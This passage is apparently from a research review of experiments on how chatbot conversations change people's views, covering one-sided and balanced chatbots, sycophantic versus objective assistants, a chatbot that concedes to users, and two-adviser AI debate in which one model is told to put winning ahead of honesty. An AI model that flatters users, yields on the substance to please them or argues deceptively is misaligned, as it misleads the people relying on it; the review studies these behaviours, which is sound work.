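Song and colleagues sorted the statements into support, opposition and no clear position, and counted any move between categories as a change, such as going from "I agree" to "I am not sure". This method missed changes in how strongly someone supported a position, so the percentages can't be compared with those from Wang's 7-point scale.

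The most informative result comes from the reinforcing group, where nine students, a third of the group, changed their stated position after talking to a chatbot that only agreed with them. Only four of the 83 students began without a clear position, so at least five of the nine had dropped a stated position that the chatbot had just supported. Some may have reconsidered when they had to give reasons, and others may have worded an unchanged opinion differently.

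The balanced chatbot's 31 percent is no higher than the rate in the reinforcing group, who heard nothing against their view. However, the groups are too small to rule out an effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the balanced and reinforcing groups runs from about −27 to 22 percentage points. The balanced chatbot also wrote the most, averaging about 1,030 words per conversation, compared with about 600 for the opposing chatbot.

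The opposing chatbot's 28-point advantage over the balanced chatbot is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 53 points. If one fewer student in the opposing group had changed position, the difference would not have been significant. The paper's summary table lists the opposing group as changing significantly more than both other groups, but the statistical tests support this only for the comparison with the balanced group.

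Students trusted the opposing chatbot almost a full point less than the balanced one, and this difference is much more secure. It is less clear that the lower trust is a drawback. Students rated whether the chatbot's advice seemed impartial, objective and credible. A chatbot that disagrees with everything isn't impartial, and low ratings for impartiality show that students noticed this.

Because the chatbot always had to disagree, it also had to switch sides whenever a student came to agree with it. One student called it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine". Two advisers with fixed and opposite positions would avoid this, and Song and colleagues suggest trying several chatbots with one viewpoint each.

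### Arguing for one's own side or the other

Research on classroom debates suggests that students become more open-minded when they argue for the side they reject, because they persuade themselves. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds when the opponent is an AI.

The experiment included 527 American Democrats and Republicans. Of these, 469 argued with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about one of four issues, such as postal voting or oil and gas drilling. Some had to defend their own view and others the opposite one, and the AI always argued against them. The median conversation lasted 16 minutes. The remaining 58 participants wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view. Participants believed they were contributing opinions for AI training, which gave them little reason to act persuaded.

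Both kinds of conversation contained both sides of the issue, but they differed in who made the case against the participant's own view. People who defended their own view read that case from the AI. People who argued for the other side had to think of it themselves, while the AI gave them reasons to keep the view they already had.

Those who defended their own view moved further toward the other side, by 0.20 standard deviations (p = 0.021). They also moved 0.43 standard deviations further than people who defended their own view in an essay (p = 0.017). People who argued for the other side moved no further with the AI than with the essay. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an articulate AI backing these people's real opinion discouraged them from reconsidering it.

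The students who used Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot also did something close to defending their own view against an AI that disagreed. The two experiments used different models, topics and countries, and in both, people moved most in that arrangement. Together they are stronger evidence than either alone that people respond to opposing arguments that someone else puts to them.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues preregistered change of position only as an exploratory outcome, and they didn't adjust their p-values for the number of tests. Because there were so few essay writers, the estimate is 0.43 but the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 0.8. The essay writers also had no conversation, so some of the gap may come from the back-and-forth rather than the AI's arguments. Of the people who were supposed to argue for the other side, 17 percent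 didn't argue against the AI, though excluding them gave a similar pattern.

The AI debated half the participants combatively and discussed the issue cooperatively with the rest. Cooperation improved feelings toward opponents more than combat did among people arguing for the other side, but the tone made no significant difference among those defending their own view.

### How long the shifts last

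Shi and colleagues, Wang, and Song and colleagues each measured positions only once after the exposure, within minutes. Zhu and colleagues invited their participants back after 14 days, and 350 returned, but they discussed a new issue, so the follow-up can't show whether the first change of position lasted. The first session had narrowed the gap between how warmly participants felt toward people who agreed with them and people who disagreed, but the gap was wide again by the second session. Defending their own view also didn't change participants' positions on three issues they hadn't discussed.

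*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, has the longest follow-up. Its GPT-3.5 chatbot presented only one side, arguing that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, regardless of the participant's own view. Participants talked with it for about four minutes, while a control group spent a similar time writing a paragraph about their own view. Both groups rated the idea on a 9-point scale before, immediately afterwards, and again up to 18 weeks later.

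| Time after the conversation | People remaining | Extra change compared with control (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 632 | 0.42 | < 0.001 |
| 1 week | 499 | 0.26 | 0.014 |
| 7 weeks | 449 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 18 weeks | 350 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The effect had shrunk by more than a third after a week and by about two thirds after seven weeks. The last figure may be a mistake, since the thesis's test statistic implies about 0.18. If so, the effect didn't fade further between weeks 7 and 18.

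Sheen nevertheless concludes that the change lasted for 18 weeks, because people who had talked to the chatbot still rated kidney markets higher than they had at the start (4.27 against 3.95, p = 0.012), while the control group's ratings had barely changed (3.57 against 3.61). But a significant change in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially when the first has three times as many people. In a direct comparison, the chatbot groups had gained 0.36 points more than the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.85, so the effect may have lasted or disappeared.

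The same problem affects the thesis's claim that only stories still worked after seven weeks. The chatbot had used four styles of argument: appeals to overall benefit, appeals to moral duty, appeals to emotion, and stories. Only stories still showed a significant change from the starting point (p = 0.045), but the styles didn't differ reliably from one another. In addition, 45 percent of participants had dropped out by week 18, and those who remained may not be typical.

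Most people know little about kidney markets, and their views on abortion or immigration may revert faster than their views on this topic. Balanced material may also leave a group's average position unchanged even at first. So to test whether its effects last, researchers would have to follow individuals, check whether those who moved after reading both sides still held their new position months later, and compare them with people who had read nothing.

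## Experiments with free conversation about a contested issue

Experiments with free conversation are closer to everyday chatbot use than comparisons of fixed formats, but it is harder to tell what their participants were exposed to. Someone who asks a chatbot about a congestion charge seldom gets a prepared debate or two matched columns of arguments. They read the answer and ask another question, so of two people who start with the same question, one may read a strong case against their own view and the other may never see it. These experiments have found that conversation changes people's positions, but that much of the change would have happened without any argument from an AI. They have also found no sign that ordinary chatbots bring opponents closer together.

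### How far people move without an AI's arguments

The best figures on this come from *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,173 American participants each considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making people work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They read a short neutral briefing, rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7, and then spent seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned activities.

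One group talked to a chatbot running on Google's Gemma 4 model. It was instructed not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's view, or try to make that view less extreme. It mostly asked questions, such as how the policy would work in practice or how someone who disagreed might reason. It could also raise one competing consideration, so some users may have met an argument that was new to them.

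A second group covered the same themes in a writing exercise. They wrote down what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might argue. The third group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again.

| Activity between the two ratings | Changed their rating | Changed category | Mean absolute change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.42 |
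| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.30 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.24 |

The categories are for, neutral and against. Moving from neutral to mild support counts as a change of category, so the second column includes more than switches between for and against.

More than one in six people in the video group changed their rating, although nothing they saw between the two ratings concerned the policy. The share who changed was 12.7 percentage points higher in the chatbot group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 19. The writing group is the stricter comparison, because its members also spent seven minutes thinking about the policy. The chatbot group's share was 7.1 points higher than the writing group's, with an interval of about 1 to 13, and this difference is only about a quarter of the 30.1 percent who changed their rating in the chatbot group.

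The chatbot made more difference to changes of category. Writing alone hardly raised these above the level in the video group, whereas the conversation roughly doubled them. Perhaps people find it harder to leave their own questions half answered when someone follows up.

After the second rating, the participants discussed the policy in groups of three for ten minutes and rated it a third time. The study mainly aimed to improve these discussions, and groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher on a standard index of how well people justify their views and respond to others. But the chatbot made no difference to how far people had moved by the end. From first rating to last, the average absolute change was 0.73 points in the chatbot group, 0.76 in the writing group and 0.79 in the video group. The video group caught up during the discussion, moving 0.70 points, compared with 0.55 for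 the chatbot group. So the chatbot seems mainly to have brought forward changes that talking to other people would have produced anyway.

Absolute movement ignores direction, so the equal totals can't rule out that the chatbot systematically steered people, though Li and colleagues take them as a sign that it didn't. The totals could still have matched if the chatbot had pushed people toward a policy while group discussion pushed others away from it. The average direction of change didn't differ between the three groups either, which is stronger evidence against steering, but with only three policies this isn't a severe test.

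### Ordinary chatbots and 65 policy proposals

The chatbot in that experiment had long, careful instructions. In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues' study of 4,088 Americans, the models were instructed only not to reveal their name or maker, so they behaved much as they would for any user. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1.

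Each participant rated the proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10. Of the 65 proposals, 29 concerned American policy, such as a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting or a monthly cash grant of $1,000 for every adult. The other 36 concerned chatbots, such as whether one with an entertaining personality may give answers that some people find offensive. The participants who discussed their topic, rather than travel, were encouraged to use the chatbot to explore their own views. On average, they talked for ten minutes and sent 6.6 messages.

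Afterwards, 44.0 percent of those who had discussed American policy said that the conversation had changed their views, as did 43.8 percent of those who had discussed chatbots. However, ratings moved over a third further in the chatbot group, by an average of 1.30 points in either direction, compared with 0.94 points in the American policy group.

We can't calculate exactly how much of this change the conversations caused, because Hewitt and colleagues show the travel group's average only in a chart and print no figure to subtract. Unreliable answers could explain most of the change, but not all of it, since they report that views shifted significantly relative to the travel group. If the differences between a person's two ratings are roughly normally distributed, unreliability alone would produce a mean absolute change of 2σ√((1 − *r*)/π), where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings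 and *r* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person when nothing has happened in between. With σ = 3, a correlation of 0.92 gives 0.96 points and a correlation of 0.85 gives 1.31 points, which are almost exactly the observed values.

In the previous experiment, the video group moved 57 percent as far as the chatbot group. If that ratio held here, the conversations would have added about 0.4 points on American policy and 0.6 on chatbots. The scales, topics and models all differ, so the true figures could easily be half or double these.

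The questions may also partly explain why people's positions on chatbots changed more. One proposal is that chatbots should draw on the views of the user's local organisations unless those views conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups, and another is identical except that it concerns national organisations. People may well answer such questions differently on a second reading even if nothing has persuaded them.

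The study also doesn't establish that people saw both sides, because Hewitt and colleagues didn't tell the models to present opposing arguments and don't report how balanced the replies were. Some participants probably got something close to a two-sided summary, while others probably got replies that supported what they already believed. Coding the transcripts for their arguments would show whether these two groups changed their positions differently.

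Across all topics together, participants' positions moved about as far with GPT-5 as with DeepSeek V3.1, even though they found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. How compelling people found a model was therefore a poor guide to how far it moved them. When Hewitt and colleagues compared the models on each of the 12 topics, only emissions targets showed a significant difference (p = 0.01), and in 12 tests at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about 11 percent of the time. These single-topic tests were weak, since each combination of model and topic had only about 43 people.

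### Comparison with deliberative polls

A change of opinion after talking to a chatbot can be welcome or unwelcome. A person may have learned something important about a wealth tax, or may have fallen for a slanted account. Hewitt and colleagues looked for a standard for judging such changes that both supporters and opponents of a proposal could accept. They chose the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s.

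The organisers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample of citizens, then bring them together to read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, the organisers repeat the survey. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issue properly. People can regard this procedure as fair without agreeing on the right answer, so if a chatbot shifts opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, that counts in the chatbot's favour, whichever direction it is.

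Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls held from 2019 to 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. For every proposal, they compared the net change in the poll with the net change after the chatbot conversations. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the conversations, both on American policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). The relationship also held among supporters of each party. The text gives no correlation coefficient, so readers can't tell how closely the two sets of shifts are related.

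In the travel group, ratings showed no such relationship with the polls (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the resemblance comes from discussing the issue with a chatbot rather than from people thinking about it on their own. The travel group can't show this, because its members talked about holidays and had little opportunity to think about taxes. A control group that wrote down its thoughts, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, would have tested this properly. The travel group was also only a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a real relationship would have been harder to detect.

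Even if a chatbot's effect on people's views closely matched a poll's, that would be only limited evidence that its influence was acceptable. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a poll by quite different means. Someone also has to choose a poll's briefing materials, and a chatbot might supply a fact that rightly moves people the other way.

The conversations did not reproduce one of the polls' best-known effects, reducing polarisation. In the polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on American policy and 0.10 on chatbots. The polls also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points (p = 0.02), whereas the conversations did not change it significantly (a rise of 0.03, p = 0.71).

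The spread of people's ratings increased significantly compared with their own first ratings (p < 0.01), but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). It is therefore uncertain whether the chatbots made people's views diverge, though there is stronger evidence that they didn't make them converge.

One explanation, which Hewitt and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. People with opposing political views are less likely to do this. A simpler possibility is that people meet their opponents in a deliberative poll but not in a private conversation with a chatbot. When participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues talked to one another, the distance between the most extreme members of each group shrank by 0.37 to 0.56 points, whatever they had done beforehand.

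People may also become more extreme just by going over their own reasons. In the same experiment, those who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video (0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.041). This was one of 18 comparisons, with no correction for multiple testing, so it might be a fluke. If it is real, some of the extra spread after chatbot conversations would appear even if the chatbot never flattered anyone.

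### A chatbot that gives way

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue against participants' positions on topics drawn from 50 everyday controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service or whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. The model opened with a strong opposing argument, and the two then debated for at least ten minutes. For half of the debaters, the model also had a profile of the participant, with their age, occupation, general outlook and reasons for their view. A third group read a single AI-written statement against their position and could look things up on the web. The researchers recruited 266 people, and their results by group cover 249.

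The paper concludes that people's opinions "barely shifted", but this is true only in comparison with the people who read the statement. The shifts were large in all three groups. On a five-point scale, ratings moved by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after a debate with the standard chatbot and 0.93 after a debate with the personalised one. Of the 166 debaters, 73 (44 percent) changed their rating.

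Everyone in the experiment read at least one opposing argument, so it tests whether debating a chatbot has any effect beyond that of reading. It can't show how much the arguments themselves moved people. The standard chatbot added 0.12 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.22 to 0.46) and the personalised one added 0.18 (−0.19 to 0.54), so debate may add nothing or a fair amount.

GPT-4o's position changed more than people's did. Jiang and colleagues had the model rate the proposal at the end of each debate, and its rating had moved 1.19 points from its starting position in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised version. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the model's position had changed, and in 36 mainly because the person's had.

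Some of this was built into the design. The instructions told the model that it "may evolve your stance" if the user raised compelling points. The model also started at the end of the scale, so any error in its final rating could only count as movement toward the user. Those ratings matched the majority verdict of two people and another model in only 66 percent of the 50 cases that the researchers checked. But error alone is unlikely to explain an average shift of more than a point, and the model would probably concede at least as readily to an ordinary user.

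Someone who debates a model that concedes after four messages encounters fewer opposing arguments than the researchers intended, and may take the concession as a sign that they were right.

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts in both people and the model. With the personalised version, people shifted 0.06 points more and the model shifted 0.29 points more. Judging by the means and standard deviations in the paper, neither difference is statistically significant.

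The study used GPT-4.1 to sort the chatbot's messages into ten persuasion strategies and judge whether the person's position shifted in their next message. Shifts were most common after messages that asked about a real organisation or source, at 83 percent, compared with 50 percent after logical arguments and 45 percent after general questions such as what the person thought about an issue. In one debate about online age checks, the chatbot asked what the participant would require of an independent organisation that monitored the checks. The participant listed some conditions and moved toward supporting the idea.

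There are several reasons to give the 83 percent little weight:

- It covers only the 73 people whose ratings had changed by the end. The chatbot may have asked the other 93 the same kind of question without any effect.
- The paper doesn't state how many messages it is based on. Five out of six would give the same percentage, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the data on strategies are sparse.
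- The sorting was unreliable. When a researcher reviewed 50 of the chatbot's messages, 37 of the 106 strategy labels were wrong.
- The change may have come first. It is natural to ask someone what a good organisation would look like once they have begun to accept that there should be one.

### Objective and flattering assistants

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people respond differently to models that differ only in how readily they agree with the user. Each of the 200 participants discussed three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

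Each participant talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. The mildly flattering version looked for what was reasonable in the user's view and disagreed only gently. The strongly flattering version put agreement ahead of accuracy. The ordinary version had no extra instructions.

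| Version | Rating changed | Moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly flattering | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People changed their rating in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions (p = 0.67). This rate alone is not enough to judge whether flattery affected people's positions, because the direction of the changes also differed. Three quarters of the changes with the ordinary version were away from the neutral point, compared with only about half with the objective version. Moving away from neutral means that people either took a side or held theirs more firmly.

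The objective version also moved people toward disagreeing with the proposals, by 0.36 points relative to the ordinary version (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56). The objective version may have raised more objections to regulation, since all three proposals would restrict or regulate something. Or most participants may have started as supporters, and the objective version may have disagreed with them more often. Naveed and Fain caution that people who moved toward disagreement didn't necessarily move away from their original side.

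Everyone in the study had a discussion, so there is no control figure to subtract from the 37 percent. The direction of the changes partly makes up for this. If no views had changed and people had only answered carelessly, moves toward neutral should have been about as common as moves away from it, because both ratings would contain the same kinds of error. With the ordinary version, 28 percent of discussions ended in a move away from neutral and 9 percent in some other change, which careless answers don't explain well. Either the chatbot's replies or the effort of putting their views into words made people's positions firmer.

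With the objective version, the split was 19 to 17. Careless answers would produce such a split, but so would good opposing arguments that softened some people's positions and provoked others into hardening theirs. Only a control group could distinguish the two explanations.

Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions. It fell in roughly 20 discussions with the objective version, compared with five with the ordinary one. This difference is tentative because the overall test for falls in confidence narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes (p = 0.056).

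People rated the objective version, which gave an independent opinion, 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering version. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. The students who used Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot reacted in much the same way.

Naveed and Fain also gave each version standard test questions in which a user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The ordinary version chose the answer that matched the user's opinion in between 72 and 80 percent of cases, where 50 percent would show no leaning, so it was not a neutral baseline. This makes it more plausible that sycophancy explains why DeliberationBench found no depolarisation, although the models there were different.

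### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement among the four experiments disappears when the average absolute movement is divided by the length of the scale. One paper concludes that people barely moved, and another that almost half changed their views. Naveed and Fain don't report average absolute movement, so only the other three experiments appear here.

| Study | What participants did | Average movement | Share of the scale |
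|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Watched an unrelated video | 0.24 of 6 points | 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Wrote alone | 0.30 of 6 points | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Talked to a neutral chatbot | 0.42 of 6 points | 7% |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Discussed American policy | 0.94 of 10 points | 9% |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Discussed rules for chatbots | 1.30 of 10 points | 13% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Read an opposing statement | 0.75 of 4 points | 19% |
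| Jiang and colleagues | Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 of 4 points | 22% |

Jiang and colleagues described less change than any of the other studies but recorded the most movement, partly because of their scale. They collected ratings from 1 to 9 and then merged them into five steps, keeping the old midpoint as its own step and combining the other points in pairs. A move from 4 to 6 therefore covered a quarter of the original scale but half of the merged one, while a move from 1 to 2 disappeared. Merging could have inflated or reduced the average movement, depending on where people started.

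The topics also differed. Few people have a settled view on GPS trackers for children, but many Americans already have one on public broadcasting or Medicaid. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment had also read a briefing before their first rating, so any effect of learning the basic facts mostly came before measurement began.

Differences in instructions probably explain some of the remaining variation between the studies. Everyone in the debate study faced arguments against their own view, which was the format that changed people's positions most in earlier fixed-format experiments. The neutral chatbot instead asked people for their own reasons, and the DeliberationBench models mostly followed the user's lead.

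The percentages of people who changed are even harder to compare than the averages. In DeliberationBench, 44 percent answered yes to a question that covered three to eight proposals at once. Coincidentally, 44 percent of people in the debate study also gave a different rating, but on a single proposal and after the scale was merged. The 37 percent in the flattery study and the 30 percent in the neutral chatbot study both refer to ratings of one proposal, but only the neutral chatbot study has a control group for comparison.

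When a model yields to the user, the arguments people receive depend on the opinions they express, which complicates all of these comparisons. Two people who start on opposite sides can use the same chatbot and each come away with more support for their own side. Individual positions would change, but moves in opposite directions would largely cancel out. This fits DeliberationBench, where individual ratings moved but the parties came no closer. To find out how much yielding matters, researchers would need to keep the topic and scale the same, vary only whether the model holds its position, and include a group that writes alone.

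## Two AI advisers arguing over claims that can be checked

When a question has a known answer, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones, researchers can separate people who corrected a mistake from people who gave up a correct answer. They can't do this when people change their rating of a wealth tax after talking to a chatbot, because nobody can establish whether they were right to change it. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, rises only if more people corrected a mistake than gave up a correct answer, so it may change little even when many people switch answers.

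The method comes from AI safety research. People may have to supervise models that know more than they do, so in 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. In several, the questions were about a text the judges couldn't see, so the judges had little reason to hold a position beforehand.

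### COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The 121 claims addressed, for example, whether hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients and whether men often have more antibodies than women after exposure.

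In each session, a participant judged one claim true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and spent three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o before judging the claim again. With two advisers, one copy of the model argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false, and the participant could question either. With one adviser, the model defended whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. The advisers could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false answer, and they were told to put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". Unlike the characters in the persona debates on policy questions, the advisers had fixed sides, and a participant couldn't avoid the opponent.

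Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with two advisers and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with one. People also switched less often with two advisers, in 24 percent of sessions among mainstream participants and 28 percent among sceptics, compared with 38 and 35 percent with one. The percentages in the paper are detailed enough to recover the number of switches in each direction:

| | Two advisers | One adviser |
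|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 448 | 448 |
| Switched | 117 (26%) | 164 (37%) |
| Wrong to right | 74 | 79 |
| Right to wrong | 43 | 85 |

With two advisers, people corrected about as many mistakes as with one, but gave up only half as many correct answers. They switched answers 47 more times with one adviser than with two, and 42 of those extra switches were from right to wrong. The second adviser therefore helped mainly by keeping people from being talked out of correct answers.

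When a single adviser disagreed with the participant, 75 percent of participants switched if the adviser was right, and 51 percent switched if it was wrong. This advantage for true arguments wasn't large enough to make up for how often the adviser was wrong. Participants had usually started with the right answer, so an adviser who disagreed with them was wrong in 140 sessions and right in 83.

When the single adviser agreed with them, 14 percent of participants still switched answers. Some may have found the case for their own answer unconvincing, and others may have been guessing both times. Rahman and colleagues had no control group to show how many people would have switched without any advice.

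People's confidence became more accurate with two advisers and less accurate with one. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 if they were right and 0 if they weren't, so lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with two advisers and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with one. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing a single adviser.

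### Mainstream and sceptical participants

According to the abstract, debate helps sceptics move toward accurate views, with "+4.7% accuracy". That figure is the gap between sceptics' final accuracy with two advisers and with one, not their improvement after hearing two advisers, which was 7.0 percentage points.

| Participants | Two advisers | One adviser | Gap in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
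| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Both groups gained about 7 points in accuracy from hearing two advisers. The gap between the one-adviser and two-adviser formats differs between the groups because a single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Among mainstream participants, 22.9 percent of sessions with one adviser ended in a switch from right to wrong, compared with 8.6 percent with two (p < 0.01). Among sceptics, the 4.7-point gap between formats was not significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference in the overall pattern of switches (p = 0.39).

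That doesn't establish that the second adviser helps sceptics less. Rahman and colleagues tested whether its benefit depended on people's views, and that result was not significant either (p = 0.13).

The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, although sceptics might be expected to hold more mistaken beliefs. Many of the claims were technical, and a person's opinion on whether the virus was man-made doesn't help them much in judging a claim about antibody levels in men. The study is therefore better evidence about how people judge unfamiliar details of a controversial subject than about whether a sceptic would give up the belief that vaccines don't work.

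### Starting confidence

Rahman and colleagues also divided the sessions by how confident people were in their first answer.

| Starting confidence | Wrong answers corrected (two advisers / one) | Right answers lost (two advisers / one) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% / 53.6% | 11.8% / 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% / 46.5% | 20.2% / 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% / 41.9% | 13.1% / 26.7% |

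People with two advisers lost fewer right answers at all three levels of confidence, and each difference was significant. The differences in corrected mistakes were not significant at any level. Final accuracy differed most among people with low confidence, at 76.7 percent against 56.4 percent, but the percentages imply that this group included only 30 of the two-adviser sessions. The 11.8 percent is probably two people out of 17.

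People who were confident and wrong were harder to correct, especially with two advisers, who changed the answer in only a third of these sessions. A single adviser did somewhat better. The difference may be chance (p = 0.29), but a real difference would make sense. A second adviser can defend the truth against a misleading one, but when the first adviser is correcting a participant's mistake, the second defends that mistake.

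### Who heard which format

Rahman and colleagues didn't assign people to formats at random, which weakens the comparison between one adviser and two. All 68 participants did the single-adviser sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Such people may be harder to mislead in any format. They had also practised, and may have learned to be suspicious after several sessions with an adviser that was wrong half the time.

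Initial accuracy was similar in the two formats, so the selected people didn't know much more about COVID-19. But initial accuracy doesn't measure how well people resist a bad argument, which is where the formats differed. This selection problem affects the 7-point gain with two advisers less than the 10-point gap between the formats, because the gain compares each person with themselves.

Each participant also contributed several sessions, on average 6.6 with one adviser and 8.8 with two, which widens the uncertainty, as with the rap debates. If answers from the same person correlate at 0.1, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point gap is about 2 to 18 points, instead of 4 to 16.

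The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage of 4 to 10 percent for two advisers over one, so the COVID-19 result is at the top of the range.

### A second study, with unfamiliar claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of repeated sessions by giving each person only one claim. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. No outside experts checked the statements, so a few items in the answer key may be wrong or debatable.

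Participants chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. Everyone chose again afterwards. Carro and colleagues selected participants so that roughly half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

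| | Two advisers | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Wrong to right | 19 (21%) | 16 (20%) |
| Right to wrong | 4 (4%) | 18 (23%) |

The improvement with two advisers was significant (p = 0.028), and the pattern closely matches the COVID-19 study. People corrected their mistakes at the same rate in both formats, but they switched away from right answers far more often with a single adviser. Confidence also rose most with a single adviser, from 57 to 73, although accuracy didn't improve.

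The 16-point gain probably overestimates the effect of reading the debate. The debate group started at 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of the rise is probably regression to the mean. Another 232 people in the study read debates of the same kind and answered again before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one experiment and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in another, but neither rise was statistically significant. Across all 324 readers, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, or about 10 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 16.

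These results confirm, with a different model and different claims, that people become more accurate after hearing two opposed advisers and that they seldom abandon a right answer. The evidence that two advisers are better than one overall is weaker. Even with the pooled readers, the gap in final accuracy is about 10 points, with an interval from −2 to 22. Carro and colleagues also seem to have recruited people for each format separately, and they describe random assignment to claims but not to formats. The formats differed in more than the number of advisers, since people read the debates but held a live conversation with the single adviser. Like the COVID-19 study, this one had no group that answered twice without advice.

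People who started with lower confidence gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more from the debate than people who started with higher confidence, depending on where the researchers set the cutoff. None of these differences was significant (all p > 0.15), so they add little to the COVID-19 results, though they are compatible with them.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a related claim. For instance, after reading about the supersonic ban, a person might answer a question about a supersonic crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first claim and 58.4 percent on the related one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

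### When less movement is better

In both studies, two arguing advisers changed fewer answers than a single adviser but left people more accurate. Judging the formats by how many people they moved would have favored the single adviser. However, the single adviser was wrong about half the time by design, and the advantage of resisting it depends on that error rate.

In the COVID-19 sessions, people who talked to a single adviser were right 84 percent of the time if the adviser was right and 37 percent if it was wrong. If the adviser is right in a proportion *q* of sessions, their expected accuracy is therefore roughly 0.37 + 0.47*q*. This equals the 70 percent that people achieved with two advisers when *q* is about 0.7. Above that, a single adviser would be better, assuming that people respond to its arguments in the same way. They would probably trust a more reliable adviser more, so the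 true threshold could be lower.

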